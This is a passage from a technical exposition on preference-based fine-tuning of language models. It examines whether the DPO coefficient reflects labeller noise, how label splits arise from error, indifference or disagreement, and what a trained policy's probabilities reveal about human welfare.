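
Distortion measures the welfare loss in the least favourable population, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured the welfare of people whose ratings they had held back. They trained NLHF and a new method that can serve different mixtures of responses to different groups, such as age groups or coffee experts. With perfectly precise choosers, the worst-case factor is infinite, but the measured ratio for the worst-off group averaged only 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under the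 new method. At h = 4, where the worst-case factor is 2.07, the measured ratios averaged 1.27 and 1.09.

The study also found that judging a single policy by the whole population's average welfare can hide losses for some groups. NLHF raised average welfare compared with an untrained policy that chose among the coffees at random, but it lowered welfare for several groups. The worst-off group's ratio was 1.12 under the untrained policy, which was better than under NLHF. The new method gives each group a guaranteed ratio, which approaches 1 when the group's members share a favourite that the KL limit allows. This agrees with the earlier point that precise choices cause a loss only when people disagree. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts, and the simulated labels followed the assumed choice model exactly.

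The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would not change the labels, but in the population with uninformative labels it would reduce the ratio from 2.48 to 1.11, while the absolute loss would stay at 0.12. A developer who wants to use the ratio must therefore decide what counts as zero welfare, which comparison data cannot establish. The model also assumes that everyone chooses with equal precision.

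*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that NLHF may be too pessimistic for fine-tuning because it optimises against a worst-case opponent. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that NLHF can settle on a single response that a majority prefers, so a model that offers each user several responses to choose from may supply the same one every time. They prove that for any number of responses, there are populations in which NLHF can guarantee a win rate of barely more than one half against a rival's single response. Training for a game with more players guarantees a win rate of k/(k + 1) with k responses, or 80 per cent with four. This result is a reason to preserve variety for users' benefit, even if the policy's probabilities match nobody's choices.

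## Whether the coefficient in DPO describes the labeller

When a developer trains a reward model first and a policy second, human noise and the KL penalty belong to separate steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps into one loss function with a single coefficient. A derivation of the loss shows that this is the KL coefficient, κ, and that its value gives no information about the labellers. It can be mistaken for a measure of how noisily people label because it multiplies a gap between two responses inside a logistic curve, just as h multiplies the utility gap in the model of a noisy chooser.

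### From the optimal policy to the loss

Recall the equation that links the fitted reward to the KL-tilted policy, q:

r(y) = κ × log[q(y)/ref(y)] + κ × log Z.

Rafailov and colleagues use this equation in reverse. They treat the policy in training, π, as if it were already optimal for some reward, and work out that reward from the policy's probabilities. Nobody could compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term containing Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is κ × M, where

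M = log[π(A)/π(B)] − log[ref(A)/ref(B)].

M is the amount by which training has changed the policy's log-odds of producing A rather than B. It is zero at the start. With F again for the logistic curve, the policy's implied prediction of human choice is

P(A preferred to B) = F(κ × M),

and the DPO loss for a label that favours A is −log F(κ × M). Training lowers the average of this loss over all the labels. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy can express any Bradley-Terry reward in this way, up to the usual constant for each prompt. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't restrict which preferences the method can learn.

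### The same predicted choices at every coefficient

Suppose 80 per cent of the labels for a pair favour A, the labels are unlimited, and the policy can take any form. The average loss for the pair is

−0.8 × log F(κ × M) − 0.2 × log F(−κ × M).

The loss is lowest when F(κ × M) = 0.8, which means κ × M = 1.386. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) states the general rule that, at the optimum, κ × M equals the log-odds of the labels, including any noise in them.

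At κ = 0.5, M has to be 2.77, so training multiplies the policy's odds for A by 16. At κ = 0.1, M has to be 13.86, and training multiplies the odds by about a million. The predicted rate at which people choose A is 80 per cent in both cases, so the coefficient has changed only how far the policy moves.

Changing a true precision parameter, by contrast, would change how often the person chooses A. If h halves while the utilities stay fixed, the person's log-odds of choosing A fall to 0.693, and they choose it only 67 per cent of the time. Changing κ has a similar effect only if the policy is frozen. For example, if we kept the policy trained at κ = 0.5 but put 0.1 into the formula, the predicted share for A would drop to 57 per cent. Training at 0.1 cancels this drop by moving the policy further from the reference model.

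Label noise affects M but not κ, which the developer sets. *ROPO* (2024) analyses the case where a fixed fraction of labels flip at random. If one label in ten flips, the share favouring A falls from 80 to 74 per cent, and the optimal DPO policy predicts 74 per cent at every κ. At κ = 0.5, training then multiplies the odds for A by about 8 instead of 16.

Real training runs can come close to this pattern. Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model on the same preference data at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, halving the learning rate at 0.02 to compensate. The two runs had nearly identical losses on held-out labels, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. On a second dataset, the divergences differed by a factor of about 10.

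The original DPO experiments also varied the coefficient while keeping the labeller the same. In one task, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film reviews. The classifier's more positive review was always labelled as preferred, so the choices had no randomness. They trained policies on these labels at κ = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and described the coefficient as a setting for "policy conservativeness".

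### Adding the labeller's precision to the loss

The DPO loss, like the reward model's, fixes h at 1. To make h explicit, suppose the developer wants to penalise divergence relative to true utility, with a coefficient c. The optimal policy is then proportional to ref(y) × exp(u(y)/c), so u(A) − u(B) = c × M. A labeller of precision h has log-odds of h times this gap, and the loss for a label favouring A becomes

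−log F(h × c × M).

The coefficient in the ordinary DPO loss is therefore κ = h × c. A value of 0.1 could mean h = 2 and c = 0.05, or h = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Kruzhilov derives the same relation using a noise scale of 1/h, and warns against interpreting the coefficient as literal annotator noise unless something else fixes the reward's scale.

For a fixed policy, the labels can determine at most the product h × c. If the policy can also change, the labels don't determine even the product, because a different M can compensate for any value of it.

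The relation does give developers a legitimate reason to consider the labellers' precision when choosing κ. Suppose a developer wants c to be 0.1. With careful labellers (h = 2), κ should be 0.2, and with careless ones (h = 0.5) it should be 0.05. Both choices lead to the same policy. But κ reflects h here only because the developer measured h separately and used it to set κ. Someone who saw only the training settings could not work out h.

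### Limited data and limited models

It is more reasonable to read the coefficient as labeller noise when data and models are limited. In practice, many pairs have only one label, the same parameters have to fit every pair, and training stops early, so the coefficient can change the predicted choices. Suppose a model cannot change the log-odds for a pair by more than 5. At κ = 0.5 it can still predict a choice probability of exactly 80 per cent, but at κ = 0.1 it can predict at most 62 per cent. A small κ then acts somewhat like an assumption that the labellers are noisy, because it keeps the predicted probabilities close to 50 per cent.

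The coefficient also scales each training update, because the slope of the loss with respect to M has size κ × F(−κ × M), which is κ/2 at the start of training. In *SP^2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this to give unreliable labels less influence. They argue that using a single coefficient implicitly assumes a "uniform signal-to-noise ratio" across the dataset, although some pairs differ in safety or accuracy and others only in style. Three language models rated the size of the difference in each pair and their confidence that the label was right. The product of the two ratings set the pair's coefficient, from 0.03 for the lowest products to 0.3 for the highest.

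On a benchmark that corrects for response length, the method had a higher win rate than a single tuned coefficient for two of four models. It also removed the need to search for that coefficient separately for each model.

He and colleagues describe small coefficients as keeping the policy closer to the reference, but at the exact optimum they move it further away. If 80 per cent of labels favoured the same response in two pairs, the optimal M would be 4.6 at κ = 0.3 and 46 at κ = 0.03, so the supposedly less reliable pair would move the policy ten times as far. Their description fits early training, when a pair at 0.3 has ten times the influence of one at 0.03. Once M passes about 10.4 in both pairs, the pair at 0.03 has more influence. The method's benefit therefore probably depends on stopping training well short of the optimum.

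*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the coefficient κ for each pair during training. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy's odds for the chosen response would change if κ were slightly smaller or larger. It does this by mixing the outputs of the current model and the reference, which adds almost no computation because DPO computes both anyway. If a smaller κ would steadily raise the odds, the method uses a smaller κ for that pair at that step. If a larger κ would, it uses a larger one. Otherwise it leaves κ unchanged. The average κ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

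In the ε-DPO paper's tests on general chatbot benchmarks, the method did better than standard DPO and most of its variants. It also did better than β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts the coefficient for a whole batch at a time.

The adjustment uses no information about the labeller beyond the label itself. Apart from a correction for renormalising at each token, the test checks whether M is positive for the chosen response, meaning that training has so far moved the policy towards it. The coefficient falls for pairs where the model has moved in the direction of the label and rises where it has moved the other way. Lee and colleagues say that this variation reflects the model's confusion when judging preferences. A mistaken label can cause such confusion, but so can a correct label on a difficult question.

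*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports a more direct relation between noise and the best coefficient.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports that the best coefficient fell as the share of noisy data used to train the reference model rose. When that data was entirely low-quality, a coefficient of 0.01 did better than 0.1. The paper's explanation is that a model starting from a worse reference needs to be allowed to move further from it. The best coefficient therefore changed even though the preference pairs, and any noise in their labels, stayed the same.

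Even when label noise affects the best κ, the direction can vary. A developer who wants a fixed trade-off in units of utility should lower κ when labellers are noisier, because κ = h × c. A developer with few labels may need to raise it, because noisier labels leave larger errors in what the model learns. A best value of 0.05 could therefore occur with either careful or careless labellers. A correlation between κ and noise in one set of experiments can help with tuning, but it doesn't make κ a measure of noise.

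Researchers who want to model labelling errors usually add a separate parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which assumes that a fraction ε of labels are flipped and uses the loss

[(1 − ε) × (loss for the label as given) − ε × (loss for the reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, where flips reduced the share for A from 80 to 74 per cent, setting ε = 0.1 restores the prediction of 80 per cent, which no choice of κ would do at the exact optimum. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also handles unreliable annotators with separate weights and keeps the usual coefficient.

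### Unanimous labels

If every label for a pair favours A, the log-odds of the labels are infinite. The loss keeps falling as M grows, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability at any positive κ. The KL penalty therefore fails to keep the policy near the reference, however strong it is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure.

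Labels can be unanimous even when people are not. If people prefer A 80 per cent of the time, five independent labels will all favour A about a third of the time, and if there is only one label, it is unanimous by definition.

A parameter for labeller noise would prevent the problem. One variant of DPO, cDPO, assumes each label is wrong with probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and unanimous labels, its optimal prediction is 90 per cent instead of 100. The policy's odds for A then grow by a factor of 9 at κ = 1 and 81 at κ = 0.5, so κ again controls how far the policy moves.

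Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected because reward models underfit such labels, so the fitted reward gap stays finite and the KL penalty can still counter it. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds in the objective with the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1. For two responses and unanimous labels, the optimal M is then finite and equals 1/(2κ). At κ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds for A by about 148.

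Some training data is unanimous by design. For example, the labels that Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues derived from country scores are opposite for the United States and Mexico on all 658 training scenarios. The DPO loss still needs a coefficient, even though these labels contain no choice noise for it to describe.

### A separate exponent for sharpness

In DPO, κ determines both how sharply the policy responds to the labels and how strongly the reference influences it. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) separates these roles. (Soft Preference Learning, the similarly named method of Slocum and colleagues, separates them by weighting entropy and the reference independently.) The preference part of its loss, for a label favouring A, is

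−(1/α) × log F(α × log[π(A)/π(B)]).

The reference policy doesn't appear in this formula. A separate KL penalty, estimated from the model's own samples, keeps the model near the reference. DPO compares the model with the reference only on the labelled responses, so it has less direct control over the model's behaviour on other text.

With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the preference part of the objective alone has a unique optimal policy, proportional to exp(r(y)/α). KL-regularised training with a uniform reference and κ = α would reach the same policy, so this policy matches the labellers' own choice distribution at α = 1. Adding the KL penalty generally moves the policy away from this optimum.

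The exponent α isn't the labellers' precision either. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, α times the policy's log-odds equals 1.386 at the optimum for any value of α, so the predicted share of people choosing the preferred response again stays at 80 per cent.

### What researchers call the coefficient

Rafailov and colleagues introduce the coefficient as a parameter that controls deviation from the reference policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly describes it as balancing reward against KL distance and adds that its best value depends on the model and the data.

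Other descriptions make the coefficient sound more like a property of the chooser. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* calls it a "temperature", and Lee and colleagues call it the "inverse temperature of a binary classifier". Both can be right, because a larger κ makes the policy more random when the reward is held fixed, but makes the predicted human choices less random when the policy is held fixed. Kruzhilov calls the coefficient an effective inverse scale of preference noise, with the warning about units, and He and colleagues connect it to the reliability of individual pairs. None of these works equates it outright with human rationality.

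The theory models human noise separately from the KL coefficient. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the randomness in labels to annotators' biases, which it assumes follow a standard logistic distribution. That assumption fixes the noise scale at 1 before any KL coefficient is introduced. Kaufmann and colleagues define a separate "rationality coefficient" for the precision of a human labeller.

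The meaning of β can even change within a single derivation. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes the optimal policy with exp(β × reward), which makes β the inverse of the KL coefficient. But its DPO loss multiplies M by β, as is standard, when the inverse definition would require dividing M by β.

A developer can use DPO's logistic loss to fit labels without claiming that people choose by a logit rule or that κ describes how they choose. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *DPO Unchained* that, within a broad family, any valid combination of reward formula and loss is compatible with any of the human choice models they consider.

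## Whether variation in the labels is error, indifference or disagreement

An 80 to 20 split in the labels can arise in several ways. Everyone may prefer response A but sometimes pick B by mistake. Everyone may find the two responses almost equally good. Or 80 per cent of people may firmly prefer A while the other 20 per cent firmly prefer B. The fitted reward gap is 1.386 in all three cases, so a given κ and reference policy lead to the same KL-tilted policy. The effect of that policy on people's welfare depends on which case is true.

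### What is at stake in each case

Suppose everyone values A at 1 and B at 0 and chooses with a precision of 1.386, which produces the 80 to 20 split. A policy that always gives A has an average welfare of 1. A policy that copies the split has an average welfare of 0.8, because it gives B a fifth of the time.

The same split appears if everyone values A at 0.5 and B at 0.4 and chooses with ten times the precision. Copying the split then lowers the average value by only 0.02.

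For firm disagreement, suppose that 80 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, that the rest value B at 1 and A at 0, and that nobody makes mistakes. Always giving A produces an average value of 0.8. Copying the split gives the majority its favourite 80 per cent of the time and the minority its favourite 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But the labels would look the same if the minority cared much more, as in the last row of the table, where B is worth 5 to them.

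| Origin of the split | Always A | 80/20 sampling | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preference for A, with errors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Near-indifference | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Firm disagreement, equal stakes | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Firm disagreement, minority stake of 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With a uniform reference, κ = 1 gives the sampling column and κ = 0.1 gives almost exactly the "always A" column. Sharpening is better when the split comes from error or from disagreement with equal stakes. Matching is better when the minority has much more at stake. When people are nearly indifferent, the choice between sharpening and matching hardly matters.

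Sampling is never the best policy in the table. Average welfare is linear in the probability of A, so sampling always falls between "always A" and "always B". It does better than "always A" only when the minority stake is above 4, because B then has the higher average utility, but in that case "always B" does better still. A developer who could tell which group a user belonged to would do best by giving each group its favourite, which would yield an average welfare of 1.0 with equal stakes and 1.8 with a minority stake of 5.

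### How often people agree with one another

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when it comes from the labellers' beliefs and experience. Agreement rates cannot separate the two, because an 80 to 20 split gives an agreement rate of 68 per cent whatever caused it.

The disagreement rates show that splits are common. Slocum and colleagues cite 37 per cent disagreement for their chat dataset, HH-RLHF, which is what we would expect if labellers split about 75 to 25 on every pair. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 new participants to label pairs from the same dataset, and their labels matched the existing ones only 56.1 per cent of the time.

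Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two other datasets. Labellers diverged on about 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and noted one or more causes that could explain each split. In MultiPref, they listed length for 38 per cent of the sample, formatting for 20 per cent, an ambiguous prompt for 20 per cent and mistakes in a response for 14 per cent. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste or unclear prompts, and little from labellers' errors.

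This evidence is suggestive, but a difference in length could seem to explain a split without having caused it, and nobody asked the labellers to choose again. The list has a category for mistakes in the responses but none for mistakes by the labellers, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, so it can't be used to estimate how common those are.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models predicted similar reward gaps for contested pairs and for pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual label. A fitted reward may therefore misstate how divided the labels are, in addition to leaving out why they are divided.

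If the split comes from differences between groups, different kinds of labeller should give different answers. MultiPref can be used to test this because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair of responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of these pairs, but chance alone could produce a figure of this size. If all four labellers drew their answers from the same 80 to 20 split, the two groups would choose opposite winners in 11 per cent of the cases where both members of each group agreed.

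Another of Jha's results counts against simple error. If everyone shared the same preferences, labellers should disagree less when one response comes from a much better model. But the experts' and crowdworkers' majority labels differed on 48 to 51 per cent of pairs, whether the two models were close or far apart in quality. These figures cover the whole dataset and depend on a rule for breaking ties. The test is also weak, because a model's average quality is a poor guide to the quality of any particular response.

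### How often people agree with themselves

Asking the same person twice can help distinguish firm disagreement from shared error or near-indifference, which a single label cannot do. If people firmly disagree, each person gives the same answer both times. Under shared error or near-indifference, if the errors on the two occasions are independent, a person's two answers agree only 68 per cent of the time, no more often than the answers of two strangers.

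The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. That is also the rate expected if, for every pair, they had an 80 per cent chance of choosing one response and a 20 per cent chance of choosing the other, independently each time. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one response much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With so few people and comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

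Answers were much more stable in a different task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between people was modest, at 0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Together, these results suggest lasting differences between individuals, but judging similarity differs from choosing a favourite, and a one-point shift could reverse a slight preference.

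Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. In one dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of pairs.

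People who rated similar prompts less consistently also rated them as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance.

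After participants in Wu's experiment chose between two responses, the next page sometimes presented the rejected one as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of 200 such swaps. This is consistent with near-indifference, but noticing a swap also depends on memory. A person could choose carefully, for good reasons, and still not recognise the text a moment later.

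### Repeated comparisons and calibration tasks

If the same people label a pair more than once, we can estimate how much of a split is disagreement. Suppose that 80 per cent of labels favour A and that people repeat their own choice 82 per cent of the time. If everyone is equally reliable, each person must pick their own favourite 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Then 87.5 per cent of people prefer A. Of the 20 per cent of labels that favour B, about 11 points come from people who prefer B and 9 from people who prefer A but chose B by mistake.

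The calculation assumes that people's preferences stay the same between sessions and that their errors are independent. A change of mind will therefore look like carelessness, and people who remember their first answer will look too reliable. The calculation also requires a dataset that records who gave each label, and Jha found that few do. Some researchers already use repeated labels to judge the labellers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want a robot to take, gives more weight to participants who answer the same 20 scenarios consistently. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this kind of check with expert labels and notes that checking people against their own earlier answers avoids confusing carelessness with a difference of opinion.

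Repetition cannot separate shared error from near-indifference, because both lead to the same repeat rate. To tell them apart, the developer needs an estimate of people's precision, h. In the calibration tasks of Ghosal and colleagues, the researcher assigns the reward and so knows the utility gap. If people pick the better option 80 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, h is 1.386. If they do so when the gap is 0.1, h is 13.86. The developer can then divide the log-odds on a new pair by h to get that pair's utility gap, provided everyone has the same preference.

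Calibration and repetition therefore work best together. Repeated labels show whether people share a preference, and calibration then shows how much the choice matters to them. Calibration assumes that people are as precise about their own preferences as about assigned ones, which may not be true.

### Response times

Neither method shows whether one group cares more than another. Choices alone don't even establish which response has the higher average utility, unless the researcher assumes something about how utilities vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that response times can replace that assumption. They rely on psychologists' finding, across many tasks, that people decide faster when the options differ more in value.

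Let p be the share of people who choose A. Let G_A(t) be the fraction of A choices that people have made by time t, and G_B(t) the same fraction for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as high an average utility as B if

(1 − p) × G_B(t) ≤ p × G_A(t) for every t.

In other words, at every moment at least as many people have chosen A as have chosen B.

In the example of firm disagreement with equal stakes, both groups decide equally fast, so A is always ahead and the test correctly favours A. If the minority's stake is 5, its members decide first. For a while, 20 of every 100 people have chosen B and none have chosen A, so the test doesn't favour A. If the minority's stake were 2, the test would also fail to favour A, although A would still be better on average. A failed test therefore doesn't settle whether A is better on average, and the test can never favour a response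 that most people reject.

The method assumes that response time falls as the utility gap grows, and that the same relation holds for everyone. It does not require the errors to follow a logit or any other particular form. If the errors are symmetric, as in the logit model, the test identifies the better response whenever there is one.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) obtains more information from response times by making stronger assumptions. It uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance of evidence reaches a boundary. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap. With a boundary at distance b on either side, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model with h = 2b, so more cautious people, who have a larger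 b, choose more precisely.

Response times can separate error from near-indifference in this model. If two people both split their choices 80 to 20, but the gap in value between the options is a tenth as large for the second person, that person's boundary must be ten times as far away. Under the model, the second person then takes 100 times as long to decide on average.

Echenique and colleagues give each choice a positive or negative sign and a weight that is large for fast choices and close to zero for slow ones. They prove that the average of these signed weights converges to the population's average utility gap, even if people are anonymous and each labels only one pair. They estimate b from the same response times. If the minority's stake is 5, the average gap between A and B is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so enough data would show that B is better despite its smaller share of the labels.

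They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. The method's similarity to this target was about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a standard fit to the choices alone. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but it could only be small because the standard method was already so close.

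The method assumes everyone has the same boundary. A labeller who clicks without reading is also fast, and the method would treat that person's choices as strong preferences. Reading time is another problem, since comparing two long answers takes a while even when one is clearly better. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a fixed reading time but leave open the case where it varies between people. They also point out that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that collecting them takes almost no extra effort.

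### Varying the assumed precision with the likelihood of bias

Errors can also favour the worse response. When people read about Linda, a former student activist, most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a shared bias leads 80 per cent of people to choose A when A is worth 0 to everyone and B is worth 1, always giving A yields 0. Sampling A and B at the rates people chose them yields 0.2 on average, and always giving B yields 1.

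Horter and colleagues address this case by varying the precision from label to label. The language model that acts as judge estimates the probability, D, that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and the precision for that label is

h = F(k × (θ − D)),

where F is the logistic curve, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply the precision falls around it. On the larger of their two datasets, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore had a precision of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 had a precision of 0.05.

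The reward loss for each label is −log F(h × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where h is the label's precision, so labels with low precision have little influence. Suppose three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct one. If all four have a precision of 1, the fitted reward of the biased answer is 1.10 higher. If the three biased labels instead have a precision of 0.05, the fitted reward of the correct answer is about 2.45 higher. The correct answer ranks higher when the precision of the biased labels is less than a third of the correct label's.

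The larger dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The untrained model answered 42.4 per cent of the test questions correctly, so the 67.6 per cent it reached with varying precision was also an improvement on no training. When there were five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy was 53.5 per cent with varying precision and 1.8 per cent with a fixed precision of 1. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the method did much better than training with a fixed precision, but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

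The gain depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. For the 21 types it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher than with fixed precision. For the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. On the smaller dataset, the researchers also tried setting the precision according to whether the question invited bias, regardless of which answer the labeller chose. Accuracy stayed at about 9 per cent, because all the labels for a question then have the same precision and the biased majority still wins.

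The parameter in this method is better understood as a measure of trust in a label than as an estimate of h. A logit chooser of any precision picks the better response at least half the time, so low precision could not produce a three to one majority for the worse one. The information that corrects the labels comes from the judge and from a small set of examples with known answers that the researchers used to adjust it.

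The experiments used simulated labels on questions with a correct answer, so they did not include near-indifference or real disagreement. On a matter of taste, a judge that wrongly treated an unusual preference as a bias would override the people who held it. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they want.

The method changes how the developer fits the reward but does not change the KL penalty. The researchers used the same κ whether the precision was fixed or varied. Adjusting κ could not have replaced the method, because κ never changes which of two responses the fitted reward favours.

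## What the trained policy's probabilities reveal about welfare

Suppose a trained policy is at its exact optimum, and the labellers were logit choosers with the same utilities and the same precision, h. Even then, the policy's raw probabilities are a poor guide to how good its responses are for people, because they depend on the reference policy, κ and h as well as the utilities.

Suppose the trained policy produces response A four times as often as response B, and κ is 1. If the reference policy produced both equally often, people prefer A by 4 to 1. If the reference already favoured A by 4 to 1, people are split evenly. If the reference favoured A by 16 to 1, people prefer B by 4 to 1, and training has moved the policy towards B, although A is still more common.

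### Recovering the fitted reward

An observer who knows the reference policy, ref, and κ can undo their effects. The equation used to derive DPO recovers the fitted reward from the policy, q, up to a constant for each prompt:

κ × log[q(y)/ref(y)] = h × u(y) + constant.

The table shows the calculation for three responses with h = 2 and κ = 0.5.

| Response | Utility | Reference probability | Policy probability | Policy ÷ reference | κ × log of the ratio |
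|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 25.9% | 25.9 | 1.63 |
| B | 0.5 | 9% | 31.5% | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | 0.47 | −0.37 |

The policy produces C most often and A least often, the reverse of their order in utility. The last column has the right order. In it, A and B differ by 1, as do B and C, and each gap equals h times the utility difference of 0.5.

An observer who doesn't know κ can still rank the responses and compare the sizes of the gaps between them, because κ scales every gap equally. But the observer needs the reference policy even to rank them. If the developer rescaled the reward before training, the calculation recovers the rescaled reward. With a real policy, the result also includes any training error.

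### Two populations with the same policy

The recovered reward is still h times utility. If we double h and halve every utility difference, the labels, the fitted reward and the policy stay the same for any reference policy and any κ.

| | Less precise labellers, larger stakes | More precise labellers, smaller stakes |
|---|---|---|
| h | 2 | 4 |
| Utilities of A, B and C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
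| h × utility | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Average welfare gained by training | 0.36 | 0.18 |

If the developer could spend the same money on something else that raised average welfare by 0.25, training would be better for one population and worse for the other. The developer could not tell from the policy which population it serves.

Both columns have the same order of responses and the same ratios of utility differences. In each, moving from C to A is worth twice as much as moving from B to A. Ratios of the utilities themselves are less reliable because they depend on where the scale's zero is set.

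Comparing gaps across prompts also requires assuming that people are equally precise on each prompt. Suppose the recovered reward gap is 1 for both a pair of recipes and a pair of answers to a medical question. If precision h is 2 for the recipes and 0.5 for the medical answers, which are harder to judge, the utility gaps are 0.5 and 2. A small gap in the fitted reward can therefore correspond to a large difference in utility.

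Halpern and colleagues point out that when people have different utilities, dividing each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy ranks the responses by Borda score, which may not match their ranking by average utility.

The recovered reward also leaves out how welfare is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. If everyone's choices are equally noisy, the labels split evenly, just as they would if everybody were indifferent, so training gives the two responses the same reward. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can supply the missing information, although the proof depends on assumptions about how preferences vary.

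### Groups that choose with different precision

Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone chooses with the same precision. In an example that drops this assumption, half the people are careful and half are hurried. The careful group prefers A by 1 and has h = 3, while the hurried group prefers B by 1.5 and has h = 1.

B is better on average, by 0.25. But the careful group picks A 95.3 per cent of the time and the hurried group picks it 18.2 per cent of the time, so A receives 56.7 per cent of the pooled labels. A gets this majority because the groups differ in precision. If both groups had h = 1, A would receive 45.7 per cent of the labels, and if both had h = 3, 48.2 per cent.

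The next table shows how a KL-tilted policy trained on these labels behaves when the reference is uniform. In the welfare column, each group's less preferred response is worth 0 to that group.

| κ | Probability of A | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 50% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 56.7% | 0.608 |
| 0.5 | 63.3% | 0.592 |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 0.516 |

Always giving B would produce an average welfare of 0.75. No positive κ moves the policy towards B, because the fitted reward favours A. If the reference policy favoured B, B could remain the more common response, but training would still reduce its probability. At κ = 1 the policy reproduces the pooled choices exactly, but its average welfare is lower than with no training.

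### Precision as an accidental weight

A short derivation shows how precision gets into the fitted reward. Write dᵢ for person i's utility difference, u(A) − u(B), and hᵢ for that person's precision. Near zero, the logistic curve F(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. For small differences, the pooled share of labels for A is therefore approximately

1/2 + (average of hᵢ × dᵢ)/4.

When a share is close to one half, its log-odds are about four times its distance from one half. The fitted reward gap is therefore approximately

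r(A) − r(B) ≈ average of hᵢ × dᵢ.

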